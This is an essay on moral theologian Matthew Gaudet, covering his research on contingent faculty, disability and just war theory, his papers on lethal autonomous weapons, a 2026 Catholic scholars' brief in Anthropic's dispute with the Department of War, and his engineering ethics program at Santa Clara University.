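# Matthew J. Gaudet: moral theologian, teacher of engineering ethics and editor of the Vatican AI Research Group's first book

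## From mechanical engineering and the Navy to moral theology and Santa Clara

Matthew J. Gaudet is a moral theologian who teaches ethics to engineers at Santa Clara University, a Jesuit university in California. According to the university's faculty page *Matthew Gaudet*, he is an associate teaching professor, directs the School of Engineering's ethics programs and chairs its General Engineering department. He writes about war, disability, technology and universities. Since 2020 he has belonged to the AI Research Group, made up of North American theologians, philosophers and ethicists and convened at the invitation of the Vatican's Centre for Digital Culture.

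A theologian is an unusual hire for an engineering school, and Gaudet explains his role in an interview with Grush (2025), *"Engineering and the Good Life" at Santa Clara University*. When he arrived in 2018, the school had a single ethics course, which about 40 percent of its students took. The rest met the requirement in philosophy, theology or business, "untethered from their work and identity as engineers." He thought a class of engineers, who already share a purpose and many late nights, could go further than a mixed one. That is a reason to teach ethics inside the engineering school, but it would equally justify hiring a philosopher. The religious part of his explanation comes from the Jesuit aim of forming the whole person. Gaudet sees his job as helping students understand the moral commitments they already have, so that they can live by them. He now runs Engineering and the Good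 Life, a program that spreads ethics across the engineering curriculum.

Gaudet's writing uses several terms from Catholic thought. Moral theology is the branch of Catholic theology that studies how people should act and what kind of people they should become. Catholic social teaching is what the Church teaches about economic, political and social life, based on principles such as human dignity, solidarity and the common good. It began with Pope Leo XIII's 1891 letter on workers, *Rerum Novarum*. Gaudet also borrows two phrases from Pope Francis for the titles of papers on autonomous weapons. The "technocratic paradigm" is the habit of treating every problem as one of technical control and efficiency. A "culture of encounter" is a society in which people meet one another as persons and do not use or ignore each other.

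### Education, naval service and teaching posts

Gaudet earned a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering from Villanova University in 2000 and joined the US Navy's Civil Engineer Corps the same year. He served until 2005 and reached the rank of lieutenant. His curriculum vitae (Gaudet, 2023) lists training at Pensacola, Florida, followed by postings as air division officer on the USS *Juneau* at Sasebo, Japan, and then as transportation officer at Naval Base Ventura County, California.

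Gaudet then earned a master's degree in theology from Loyola Marymount University in 2006, with a thesis on cognitive disability. For the next two years he taught at Notre Dame Academy, a high school in Massachusetts. He then moved to the Graduate Theological Union in Berkeley, where he worked in admissions for a year. He completed a PhD there in Ethics and Social Theory in 2015, with a dissertation on the ethics of combat. He wrote *Eight Theories of Justice* (2025) with Karen Lebacqz, who had sat on his dissertation committee.

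Gaudet taught at universities well before he earned his doctorate. He was an adjunct professor of theology and philosophy at the University of San Francisco from 2011 to 2018. He also taught moral theology at St. Patrick's Seminary in 2011 and business ethics at St. Mary's College of California in 2014.

Santa Clara hired Gaudet in 2018 as a lecturer in engineering ethics. He became the engineering school's first director of ethics programs in 2022, according to Diaz's *Engineering and the Good Life*. By November 2025 he was an associate teaching professor, and his most recent role is department chair. He also sits on the board of the Society of Christian Ethics, a scholarly association, in the class of 2026.

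### The survey of contingent faculty

Gaudet began studying universities while working for them as a temporary employee. In the American system, the professors with the most job security have tenure, a permanent appointment that protects their academic freedom, or are on a probationary track toward it. Contingent faculty are teachers on part-time or fixed-term contracts with no path to tenure. In *University Ethics: The Status of the Field*, Gaudet (2020) writes that he entered the subject by trying to name and respond to the injustices of this arrangement.

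In 2017 he began co-convening a caucus for contingent faculty at the Society of Christian Ethics. The next year the Society's board set up a task force, which he co-chaired with the theologian Cristina Traina. The task force soon found that there was little data, so it ran its own survey. Gaudet and Traina published the results with eight other members in *Report to the Society of Christian Ethics And Cooperating Societies* (2020).

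The online survey ran from May 8 to July 8, 2019. The Society and ten partner associations in theology and religious studies emailed the link to their members and encouraged them to pass it on. Of the 2,349 respondents, 975 were tenure-track professors or administrators and 754 taught off the tenure track. The others included graduate students, ministers and schoolteachers.

| Gaudet and Traina's results | Tenure-track | Full-time contingent | Part-time contingent |
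|---|---|---|---|
| Median pay | $75,000–100,000 | $45,000–60,000 | $10,000–20,000 |
| Any access to an employer's health insurance | 95% | 94% | 25% |
| Share of working time spent on teaching | 41% | 54% | 47% |
| Share of working time spent on research and writing | 22% | 19% | 19% |

The part-time pay figure already includes every teaching job a person held. About a third of part-timers taught at two or more institutions, and one or two respondents taught at seven. Gaudet and Traina call these people "freeway fliers." Gaudet probably qualified as one himself in 2011 and 2014, when he had two employers each year. Contingent faculty generally had poor job security. 44 percent had contracts for a single term, and only 16 percent could get one longer than a year.

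Gaudet and Traina emphasize the last row of the table. Contingent teachers do research that their employers rarely pay for, and students benefit from it anyway, which the report calls an additional form of exploitation. However, the time figures are self-reported shares, and a fifth of a part-timer's working time may be far fewer hours than a fifth of a tenured professor's. Gaudet and Traina are more careful about the complaint of some 29 percent of part-timers that they really worked full time. They checked this against teaching loads and estimated that the group does about 63 percent of a tenure-track workload. That is still above the usual threshold for benefits, which most of the group did not get.

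Other surveys show a similar ranking. The American Academy of Religion's *Working Conditions for Graduate Students and Faculty in Religion Departments* found that 98 percent of departments supported the research of tenure-line faculty, 84 percent that of full-time contingent faculty and 35 percent that of part-timers. The trend has also continued. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *HDS4 Religion Profile*, 38 percent of religion department chairs estimated that their tenure-line faculty had shrunk between fall 2020 and fall 2023, while 21 percent thought it had grown. For contingent faculty, 27 percent reported growth and 17 percent reported decline.

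The survey's main weakness is its sample. All but 57 respondents belonged to at least one scholarly society, and only 36 said they worked at a public two-year college. Gaudet and Traina infer that the real situation is worse than they report, especially for Black and Latino teachers, who are overrepresented in contingent jobs according to other data. That seems right about pay and benefits. But the survey could easily overstate how many contingent teachers want a scholarly career, since people who pay dues to a scholarly society presumably hope for one.

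### Merit and the university community

In *Toward an Inclusive Faculty Community*, Gaudet (2019) complains that press coverage of adjuncts always blames overpaid administrators and proposes a union. He agrees that adjuncts' low pay is unjust, but he also objects that contingent teachers go without offices, business cards and university computers, appear on separate lists on department websites, and have no vote on the curriculum they teach. Department chairs can do little about salaries, but colleagues can do something about most of these other problems. Gaudet therefore puts much of the responsibility on tenured professors, who in his view excuse themselves with three myths.

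Gaudet disputes the claim that the tenure track rewards merit, arguing that it mostly rewards timing. In 1975, 58 percent of American faculty were on the tenure line; by the time he wrote, about 30 percent were. He concludes that "nearly half" of today's contingent teachers would have had tenure-track jobs in 1975. His figures actually give about 40 percent (28 of every 70), assuming nothing else about the workforce has changed. His broader point still holds, because between 1989 and 2007 the number of PhDs awarded each year rose 40 percent and the number of tenure-line posts only 11 percent, while the number of college graduates rose 70 percent. He also cites a Northwestern University study in which students learned relatively more from contingent teachers in introductory courses, though it covered only one university and one kind of course.

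Another myth is that an adjunct post leads to an assistant professorship. That may have been true in the 1990s, when many of the people who now give this advice were starting out. More recently, at least half of assistant professorships in most disciplines went to candidates still finishing the doctorate, and 90 percent went to people within four years of it. Those hired later had usually held research fellowships since the doctorate.

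The last is that the two classes of faculty already support each other. Gaudet's counterexample is New York University, where tenure-line professors in the arts and sciences voted to deny full-time contingent colleagues a vote in faculty meetings. His own survey provides some evidence on the other side. In the results that the Society of Christian Ethics published for its members, 69 percent of tenure-track respondents wanted the Society to subsidize contingent colleagues' conference travel, though they would give up much less by subsidizing travel than by sharing power.

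His alternative comes from Catholic social teaching, which holds that workers are owed both a wage that can support a family and a share in responsibility for the work. He pairs it with the story in John's Gospel of the man born blind, whom the town still shuts out after Jesus heals him. In Gaudet's reading, the man's blindness had been a pretext for excluding him, and "merit" is a similar pretext on campus.

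In the 2020 review essay, Gaudet connects this to a broader argument by James Keenan, a Jesuit ethicist at Boston College and his co-editor on two journal issues. Keenan claims that universities teach ethics for every profession except their own and do not believe they need it. The Boston College library had 1,321 books under "medical ethics" and five under "academic ethics." Gaudet reviews five older bodies of writing, from treatises on the purpose of the university to studies of single problems such as hazing, and finds that none of them addresses how to make the university's own culture ethical. He then argues that sexual assault, cheating, student debt and adjunct labor have a common root in that culture. This is the weakest step in his argument, because a list of scandals shows that universities have many problems but, without a comparison to hospitals or companies of similar size, cannot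 show that the problems share a cause.

*That Meritorious Title of Colleague* (Gaudet, 2022) describes more clearly what a better culture would look like. Gaudet borrows the sociologist Émile Durkheim's distinction between the solidarity of people who live alike, such as a farming town after a bad harvest, and the solidarity of people who differ and need each other's work. (Durkheim called the first mechanical and the second organic; Gaudet's essay swaps the labels in places.) Tenured and contingent professors do nearly the same job, so they ought to have the first kind of bond, but separate rules and unions prevent it. Of 115 faculty bargaining units formed in the United States between 2013 and 2019, 88 were for contingent faculty only, and just three included all faculty. Gaudet would like all-faculty unions, and perhaps shared offices and an equal say in who teaches what. He admits that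 tenured professors would have to give up their privileged position.

The evidence for all-faculty unions comes from the 2019 survey. Where one union represented all faculty, 64 percent of contingent teachers had subsidized health insurance, compared with 36 percent where contingent teachers had their own union and 37 percent where they had no union or committee. In 2020 Gaudet and Traina said they were unsure why. In 2022 Gaudet wrote that breaking down the barriers "does indeed lift all boats," which is more than a correlation can support. All-faculty unions were most common at public two-year colleges and covered only 3 percent of contingent teachers at private institutions, so some of the gap may come from the type of employer.

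Gaudet's *Merit, Solidarity, and the Common Good* (2023) examines how the merit system affects professors. He starts from studies that describe them as depressed, lonely and anxious about their careers, and questions the ideal of measuring each person's work separately. His concern has widened from adjuncts to the whole faculty.

How much of this applies depends on who contingent teachers are. Gaudet describes them as trained scholars stuck in bad jobs, and estimates that 52 percent of all American faculty fit this description. It fits theological schools, which are part of his own field, rather poorly. ATS (2024), the association of North American theological schools, found that only 39 percent of contingent faculty there would prefer a full-time faculty post, and that 66 percent of those not retired already work full time elsewhere, mostly outside the academy and often in churches. Even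 in the national survey Gaudet cites, only 47 percent of part-timers said they would take a tenure-line job. Gaudet answers that people who choose part-time work have agreed to fewer duties but not to second-class status. That is a fair reply about offices and votes, but it does little for the argument about merit and timing, because a pastor who teaches one course a year did not miss out on a tenure-track job because of the job market.

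The argument about merit has a more serious difficulty. Gaudet objects that a contingent professor with several books still ranks below the newest assistant professor, which is unjust only if merit should count. Yet he also holds that Catholic social teaching forbids sorting people into in-groups and out-groups by "ability, rank, or merit." Someone could accept all his figures and conclude that universities need a fairer contest, such as one that lets people compete for tenure at any age on their published work. The case for a faculty without ranks also needs the theological premise that people are owed a place in the community whatever they have achieved. For readers who do not share that premise, the 2022 essay offers Durkheim and the union figures, which are much less decisive.

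## War, disability and justice, and the case of autonomous weapons

Gaudet's first subject as a theologian was people with limited abilities, for whom it matters most whether a community owes people a place regardless of what they achieve. His curriculum vitae lists his 2006 master's thesis, *Wiser than Human Wisdom, Stronger than Human Strength*. The title echoes St. Paul's line that God's foolishness is wiser than human wisdom and God's weakness stronger than human strength. The subtitle describes the thesis as a step toward a "social ethic" of cognitive disability. Such an ethic is about how institutions treat disabled people, whereas bioethics usually deals with medical decisions about individuals. In 2008 Gaudet wrote the entry on intelligence tests for an encyclopedia of American disability history.

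He returned to the subject in the article *On "And Vulnerable"* (2017). Gaudet identifies several social problems that people with intellectual and developmental disabilities still face and traces them to three forces of the late nineteenth century: industrialization, urbanization and social Darwinism, the belief that human societies progress by letting the fittest win. The same forces made industrial workers miserable, and the Church responded with *Rerum Novarum* and the social teaching that followed. Gaudet argues that Catholics who want to respond to the exclusion of disabled people should therefore study how the Church responded to the suffering of the working class. He ends by proposing how to develop and promote this use of Catholic social teaching.

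The argument is attractive because it treats exclusion as a result of economic arrangements, which people can change, rather than a natural result of impairment. But the analogy with workers is limited, because *Rerum Novarum* defends people who sell their labor and deserve a fair wage. Someone who cannot hold a job gains little from a doctrine of just wages and has to rely on the more general principles of dignity and solidarity.

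Gaudet, Herzfeld and colleagues give a similar history on a larger scale in the introduction to *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They suggest reading Catholic social teaching as teaching about technology, because industry, weapons, transport and communications caused so much of the social change of the last two centuries.

### Just war theory and hard cases

Gaudet's other early subject was war. He left the Navy in 2005, and by 2007 he was publishing on Kosovo. His article *From the Ashes* (2008) is about *jus post bellum*, or justice after a war.

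That phrase comes from just war theory, the tradition of moral conditions for going to war and for fighting it. Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, lists the usual conditions for going to war: a just cause, a right intention, a legitimate authority, last resort, a probability of success, and proportionality, meaning that the war must do less harm than it prevents. A separate set of conditions, *jus in bello*, governs conduct once the fighting has started, and a side can meet either set without meeting the other. Discrimination requires soldiers to aim only at combatants and military targets. Proportionality in this second set applies to each attack, and requires that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive compared with the military gain.

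In 2011 Gaudet and William O'Neill, a Jesuit ethicist who directed his dissertation, published *Restoring Peace: Toward a Conversation Between the Just War and Reconciliation Traditions*. The conversation is needed because the two traditions can call for different responses to a war. Just war theory sorts the parties into right and wrong, which leads naturally to trials and punishment. Reconciliation aims to restore relations between former enemies, and may call for amnesty or forgiveness instead. But just war theorists have long held that the purpose of a just war is a just peace, which gives soldiers another reason not to do things that would make peace impossible.

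Gaudet's 2015 dissertation was *Moral Casuistry and the Ethics of Military Combat*. Casuistry is a method of settling hard moral cases by comparing them with clear ones and deciding which differences matter. The word has a bad reputation because Blaise Pascal accused the Jesuits of using the method to excuse almost anything. In combat, it is clear that a soldier may shoot an enemy who is firing at him but not one who has surrendered. There are also many hard cases, such as an enemy who is asleep or running away, or a teenager carrying ammunition. The rule against attacking noncombatants doesn't settle these until someone decides which clear case each one resembles.

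*Eight Theories of Justice* (2025), written with Karen Lebacqz, is broader. It shares a subtitle with Lebacqz's *Six Theories of Justice* (1986), which set the philosophers John Stuart Mill, John Rawls and Robert Nozick beside the US Catholic bishops, the Protestant theologian Reinhold Niebuhr and the liberation theologian José Porfirio Miranda. Considering secular and religious theories together matters for someone who teaches engineers, most of whom are not committed to Catholic reasoning.

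### Gaudet's papers on autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons (LAWS) select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. In 2021 Gaudet gave a talk called "Just Wars and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems" at *Tool or Surrogate: How Autonomous Should A.I. Be?*, a conference held in Ljubljana, Slovenia, by UNESCO's International Research Center on Artificial Intelligence. By 2023 he had added Pope Francis's idea of a culture of encounter. His chapter in *The Promise and Peril of AI and IA*, a collection edited by the theologian Ted Peters, is "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, Just Wars and the Culture of Encounter."

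A later piece, "Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Technocratic Paradigm," is chapter 4 of Power and Savin-Baden's *Just War Theory and Artificial Intelligence*, which came out in August 2025 with a 2026 copyright date. Santa Clara University's faculty page still lists the chapter as forthcoming.

Just war theory sets conditions that a good enough autonomous weapon might meet, but Francis's ideas of a culture of encounter and the technocratic paradigm could support further objections. On the first idea, one could object that when a machine kills on its own, nobody on the attacking side meets the person who dies, even as an enemy. On the second, one could object earlier, when planners start to treat killing as a problem of efficiency. Both objections would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. They would also apply to much of modern warfare, since the crew of a high-altitude bomber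 does not meet its victims either. The titles don't show how far Gaudet takes either objection or whether he wants a ban.

### A truck that may carry civilians

An invented example shows what the *jus in bello* conditions would demand of such a weapon. An armed drone is watching a road for a truck that carries rockets to a launch site. A truck of the right model leaves the right compound, and the drone's software estimates a 90 percent chance that the truck is carrying rockets. The thermal camera shows people in the back, and the software estimates a 30 percent chance that two of them are civilians who asked for a ride.

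The first test is discrimination. If the truck is carrying no rockets or fighters, it is a civilian truck and nobody may attack it. Just war theory sets no numerical threshold for certainty, so it doesn't settle whether 90 percent is enough. But it requires the attacker to make a serious effort to find out, so a drone that could get a better look by waiting two minutes ought to wait. If the rockets are there, the truck is a legitimate target even with civilians aboard, and the next question is whether the attack would be proportionate.

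The software can do part of that calculation. A 30 percent chance of killing two civilians is 0.6 expected civilian deaths. But to decide whether 0.6 deaths are excessive, the drone also needs a value for destroying the rockets, in units comparable with lives. That value depends on whether the rockets will hit a city tonight or sit in a warehouse, and on whether the war is nearly over. A programmer could fix an exchange rate between rockets and lives in advance, but would then be making the moral judgment for every truck without seeing any of them.

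Supporters of autonomous weapons have a serious case, which a column in the Catholic Review, the newspaper of the Archdiocese of Baltimore, summarizes fairly. The weapons might strike more precisely, kill fewer civilians, put fewer of a country's own soldiers at risk and end wars sooner. They might also prevent another My Lai, the 1968 massacre in which American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. In the example, the drone has no crew to protect, so it can wait for a better look when a frightened soldier at a checkpoint would fire. Caron goes further and argues in a book on just war theory that new military technologies can be morally mandatory, because they limit violations of the rules of war and help armies meet their duty to protect their own members.

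Malcolm Brown, James McEvoy and Eamonn O'Neill give a more cautious version in *Jus in Bello*, a neighboring chapter in Power and Savin-Baden's book. They accept that AI could improve both discrimination and proportionality, and that it is especially useful in defense, where fast calculation can be decisive. But they point out that the line between defensive and offensive uses is easy to cross. They conclude that AI used in combat is never merely another weapon, and that armies must keep reconsidering the place of the human "in, or on, the loop." A human in the loop has to approve each attack, while a human on the loop supervises and can step in.

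The usual Catholic reply is that these judgments require prudence, the virtue of seeing how a general principle applies in a particular situation. This reply is much stronger on proportionality than on discrimination. Whether a truck contains rockets is a question of fact, and a machine could well become better than soldiers at answering it, but deciding whether destroying the rockets is worth the risk to two passengers requires a moral judgment.

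Even there, a supporter of autonomous weapons could borrow from casuistry, in which people learn to judge hard cases by comparing them with clear ones. Perhaps a system trained on thousands of past strikes, each reviewed by lawyers and officers, does something similar. The best answer is probably that a casuist has to defend the comparison to other people and take the blame if it is bad. That objection is about responsibility rather than skill, so it is harder to overcome with better engineering.

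In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) raise a different objection to the My Lai argument. They object to presenting systematic killing as desirable when machines do it. Some of the worst atrocities in history were systematic, calm and well organized, so removing fear and rage from war removes only one cause of massacres. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), Schwarz also doubts that legal compliance is the right test for a weapon. She would rather ask whether current choices are likely to lead to a more violent future. That is a good question about arms races, but it can't be answered from the truck example, which involves only a single strike.

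Noreen Herzfeld, a theologian and computer scientist who edited *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* with Gaudet, also approaches the weapons through just war theory. Her *Can Lethal Autonomous Weapons Be Just?* (2022) appeared in a journal issue that Gaudet edited with Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara. She published a separate article under the same title with Robert Latiff, a retired US Air Force general. Herzfeld and Latiff (2022) start from a Pentagon strategy that encouraged experimentation and calculated risk-taking with AI and expected AI to change the pace of battle. They ask whether the old rules can still guide armies, and emphasize the technology's limits in making moral decisions. An argument from technical limits is weaker than one from the nature of encounter, since engineers may overcome the limits, but it is easier to accept for people who do not share the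 theology.

### The scholars' brief for Anthropic

In March 2026 fourteen Catholic scholars, not including Gaudet, brought similar arguments to a US federal court. The dispute was between Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes." Anthropic agreed, except for lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. According to OSV News' *Catholic moral theologians, ethicists back Anthropic in government AI showdown*, President Trump told government agencies on February 27 to stop working with the company, and Anthropic sued on March 9.

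The scholars, who signed as Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), filed a friend-of-the-court brief, in which people outside a case give the judges their views. Charles Camosy, Joseph Vukov, Brian Boyd and Green wrote its main argument. Green and Vukov are connected to Gaudet through the AI Research Group, but the arguments are the signatories' own.

The scholars claim that AI-directed autonomous weapons fail the conditions of *jus in bello* "by definition," because human judgment is part of what makes an act of war just. A human being must make particular judgments that the force is proportionate and that the attack respects the immunity of noncombatants, and these judgments are "prudential—not mere pattern matching." The scholars add other reasons, which they treat as important but less authoritative: such weapons obscure who is responsible, speed up decisions until people may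 have no time to take part, and bypass the careful thought that matters of life and death deserve.

Anthropic itself makes the weaker objection that current systems are not reliable enough. The scholars agree, and contrast the military plans with those of Waymo, which expects its self-driving cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers. But they would reject autonomous weapons "even if shown to be perfectly reliable." In the truck example, that means objecting to a machine that always spares the passengers when it should, even if human gunners sometimes kill them. This position is coherent, but the brief does not discuss the people who would die as a result.

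Whether the claim holds "by definition" also depends on what counts as a particular judgment. An officer who orders an artillery barrage does not judge each shell, so one judgment might also cover a drone that hunts tanks for an hour in an empty desert. The scholars could answer that the officer knows roughly where the shells will land, while the drone chooses its own targets. That answer seems right for a drone over a town but is less convincing in the desert. The scholars' definition also covers only weapons without "meaningful human oversight," so it may not include the desert drone.

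Their case against mass surveillance uses different principles. They argue that private communication serves human relationships, so a government that collects it for other purposes violates people's dignity. They also appeal to subsidiarity, the principle that the smallest and most local competent body should make a decision. They use the phrase "technocratic paradigm" in this part of the brief but not in the part on weapons, whereas Gaudet uses it when discussing weapons.

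In September 2026 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that the government had lawfully blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and on October 13 the company asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, since it has reversed three major rulings of this kind since 2018. A group of Catholic theologians filed a second brief supporting the company. Payne (2026), in *Teólogos católicos pedem limites para uso de inteligência artificial na guerra*, names three of them, Vukov, Jana Bennett and Michael Baggot, who had all signed the first.

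Church authorities mostly agree with the scholars about weapons. The Vatican has opposed autonomous weapons since at least 2013 and renewed its call for a moratorium in February 2026. In June the US bishops urged that judgments over life and death "must remain bound to our living consciences," as Gervasini (2026) reports in *U.S. Bishops Echo Pope Leo's Concern of AI Use in War*. But some Catholics who work on national security want to allow more military use of AI. Albert and Wiley (2026), in *Balancing Morality and Lethality in Military AI*, seek a position that preserves both an American military advantage and the sanctity of life.

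Their discussion also raises a problem for everyone who argues from *jus in bello*. The podcast's notes describe Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), as denouncing centuries of Church doctrine on just wars. If that reading is correct, the March brief's main argument has lost some of its authority for Catholics, though its point about human judgment could still stand. Gaudet's chapter on the technocratic paradigm is in a better position, because Payne reports that Leo warned against that paradigm in the same encyclical, nine months after the chapter came out.

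## Teaching ethics to engineers, and what AI ethics could learn from medicine

How engineers learn to define a problem matters if part of the trouble with autonomous weapons is that planners treat killing as a problem of efficiency. Gaudet thinks an ethics course for engineers should help form the student's character, and that ethical questions should come up during the design process, while they can still change what gets built.

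Gaudet told Grush that the single ethics course he inherited at Santa Clara, by contrast, consisted largely of famous disasters. These included the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision, and the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. He had studied many of the same cases as an undergraduate in the 1990s.

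In the worst version of such a course, an engineer with no training in ethics leads the discussion and assumes the moral is obvious. In a better one, the teacher uses *Challenger* to explain, say, John Stuart Mill's utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences for everyone affected. Gaudet taught it this way for several quarters, but he came to think that even a good version leaves students thinking that ethics is separate from engineering and may limit a design but plays no part in creating it.

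In *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014), an interview for the National Society of Professional Engineers, the sociologist Erin Cech told a story that illustrates his point. A university lab was building software to help autistic children read emotions in faces. A high school student touring the lab pointed out that the software didn't work on Black people. Everyone in the lab was white, and nobody had thought to check. A rule against harming the public would not have caught this, because nobody intended or foresaw any harm. Someone had to ask early on who would use the software.

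Still, Gaudet's approach could miss a lesson from the disasters. The night before the *Challenger* launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets argued for a delay, but their managers overruled them. Better character in the engineers would not have saved the crew. Gaudet has kept the old cases, but students now reach them only after three other courses.

### Engineering and the Good Life, course by course

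The program takes its name from Aristotle, who held that people do most things for the sake of something else. They study to get a job and work to earn money, and the chain has to end in something they want for itself. Aristotle called this *eudaimonia*. It is usually translated as "happiness," but Gaudet prefers "flourishing" because Aristotle meant a whole life lived well, not a pleasant feeling. Gaudet has students ask how a technology they are putting into the world helps people flourish.

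A course on disasters prepares students to ask whether a doorbell camera's battery could catch fire or a hacker could get the video. Gaudet's question is whether people live better on a street where every house films the neighbors. If a team asks this at the start, it might build a camera that stores nothing. If it waits until after the launch, it will probably just write a privacy policy. The drawback is that the question has no agreed answer. Engineers can't test for one the way they test a rubber seal at different temperatures, and someone whose packages keep disappearing may sincerely think the filmed street is better.

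Students start with Values in Technology, in which they work out their own values for using and designing technology. According to Santa Clara University's *Department of General Engineering*, the course draws on Catholic theology and on African Ubuntu theology, which builds on the idea that a person becomes a person through other people. They then take a two-course sequence, Culture, Tech, and the Common Good, which uses case studies from several cultures and periods to show how culture and technology shape each other.

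Students then take Ethics in Technology, which developed from the course Gaudet inherited. They learn to analyze cases using rules, rights, duties, utility and virtues, and apply these methods to newer technologies as well as old disasters. The university also offers juniors a short course, Applied Engineering Ethics, on cases from each student's own branch of engineering.

The sequence ends with the senior design project, in which teams spend more than a year building something. Gaudet encourages them to discuss the values they share and the lines they won't cross, and to hold each other to both. He told Grush that every team must write a chapter on the project's social and ethical impacts.

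In computer science, at least, a team could meet that requirement with five paragraphs that hardly touch on right and wrong. The "Societal Issues" chapter in Santa Clara University's *Template for CSEN Senior Design Thesis* (2025) has eleven possible topics, and students must write at least a paragraph on each of at least five. Ethics is one of the eleven, along with manufacturability, usability and cost, and the instructions use it as their example of a topic that a team may leave out if it can justify doing so. Ethics was also part of senior projects before Gaudet's program. In *Ethical Considerations in the Senior Design Project*, Guerrero, a 2018 graduate, had already applied ideas about virtue to choosing a team and ideas about rights to dealing with customers.

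Gaudet tells first-year students in his opening lecture that his job is not to teach them how to be ethical, because their parents, teachers and soccer coaches have been doing that for 18 years. Diaz likewise writes that he imposes no particular ethic. This seems too modest. Both theologies in the opening course treat people as members of a community, and Gaudet told Diaz that engineering should have a purpose beyond financial gain. A student who arrives believing that the market should decide what gets built will meet a lot of disagreement. That may well be good for the student, but it means the program has a view of the good life, which it ought to defend.

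His grading method suits a course meant to change people. In *The Two Types of Grades and Why They Matter to Ethics Education*, Gaudet (2021) separates marks given during a course from the final grade. The marks are part of a private conversation about the student's current progress, so they should be able to change as the student improves, while the final grade is a fixed message to later readers of the transcript. He offers three grading models that keep them separate.

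### Evidence that the program works

Every course in the program has a waiting list every term, and Gaudet no longer thinks he needs to make the courses compulsory. The waiting lists show that students want the courses, though some students may need an ethics class anyway and prefer to take it with other engineers. But waiting lists don't measure whether the courses change the students who take them. And because the courses are optional, the students who care least about the public can easily avoid them.

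There is little other evidence so far of the program's effects. As of November 2025, nobody who had taken the whole program had graduated. The newest courses, for first- and second-year students, began in spring 2024, and freshmen who took them then would normally graduate in 2027. Former students have told Gaudet that his courses mattered to them, but people who got nothing from a course rarely write to the professor. He said research on the program's effects was in progress, but neither he nor the university appears to have published results since.

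The case for the program therefore rests on Cech's evidence of the problem it is meant to solve. In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), Cech followed 326 students at four colleges, with 55 percent at MIT, 17 percent at Olin, 14 percent at Smith and 14 percent at the University of Massachusetts. The surveys began in 2003, according to eCampus News' *Technology and a ‘culture of disengagement’* (2014). Students answered as freshmen and again in their third or fourth year, and those who took engineering jobs answered a third time, 18 months after graduating.

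Cech asked students to rate, from 1 to 5, how important three things were to a successful career: professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, and understanding how people use machines. A fourth measure, "social consciousness," combined four questions about personal goals, such as improving society and helping others in need. All four measures fell significantly after freshman year and did not recover among the graduates who went into engineering.

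Students still cared about ethics after the decline. Cech's regression tables imply that by the second survey a white man at MIT with average family income still rated professional and ethical responsibilities at about 4 out of 5, but scored only about 2.5 on social consciousness.

She also asked students what their programs emphasized. Those who saw more emphasis on ethical and social issues later scored higher on all four measures, with regression coefficients between 0.26 and 0.35. Cech called this relationship causal in *Trained To Disengage?* (2010), an earlier version of the study, but wrote only that the two were "directly related" in the abstract of *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* The later wording is safer, because students who already care about ethics may be more likely to notice it in their courses.

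Two of her results are awkward for Gaudet. Emphasis on general education was associated with greater concern about the consequences of technology, and its coefficient (0.37) was slightly higher than the one for ethics (0.35). So the humanities classes that Gaudet considers too far removed from engineering may do some good. Cech also blames the decline partly on the habit of keeping social questions out of technical classes and leaving them to a separate ethics course. She would put them in ordinary engineering homework and exams. Apart from the senior project, all the courses Gaudet described to Grush are separate ethics or culture courses. Santa Clara has tried something closer to Cech's remedy in computing. A project there with a 2019 grant from Mozilla gives professors material for adding ethics to their own courses, according to Santa Clara University's *engineering ethics* page.

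The study covered four unusual colleges more than 20 years ago, and without students from other majors it can't rule out that young people in general become less idealistic between 18 and 22. Some newer evidence suggests that training helps. In *Are tomorrow’s engineers ready to face AI’s ethical challenges?*, Goldenkoff and Cech describe a survey of more than 500 working engineers. Those trained in ethics and public welfare were 30 percent more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work and 52 percent more likely to have acted on one. If both figures cover all the engineers surveyed, trained engineers who noticed an issue were only about 17 percent more likely to act than untrained engineers who noticed one, so most of the extra action could come from noticing more issues. Engineers who care about ethics may also be more likely to seek out the training or to remember it.

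The waiting lists put Gaudet in a good position to gather better evidence. If Santa Clara assigned the scarce places by lottery and asked both winners and losers Cech's questions, it could compare students who all wanted the course. This would cost little, and other universities would learn much more from it than from another full classroom.

### The comparison with early bioethics

Gaudet uses medicine as his example of a profession that learned to take ethics seriously. In *What Can Bioethics Teach AI Ethics?* (2021), an essay for AI and Faith, a group that studies AI from religious perspectives, he argues that AI ethics is roughly where medical ethics was in the late 1960s.

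Gaudet draws four parallels between medical ethics and AI ethics. Both fields followed rapid technical progress that raised new moral questions: organ transplants, dialysis and the contraceptive pill in medicine, and language processing and biometric identification in AI. Both attracted scholars from many disciplines, including theology, philosophy and law. In both, these scholars at first worked separately, so few doctors read what philosophers wrote about medicine. Neither 1960s medicine nor the tech industry had the resources or the culture to make ethics a regular part of the work.

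Medicine then changed within about a decade. The Hastings Center opened in 1969 and Georgetown University's Kennedy Institute of Ethics in 1971, and both became clearinghouses for the field. In 1972 the public learned about the Tuskegee study, in which researchers had observed hundreds of poor Black men with syphilis for four decades and left them untreated long after antibiotics could cure the disease. A national commission on research with human subjects followed, and hospitals set up ethics boards.

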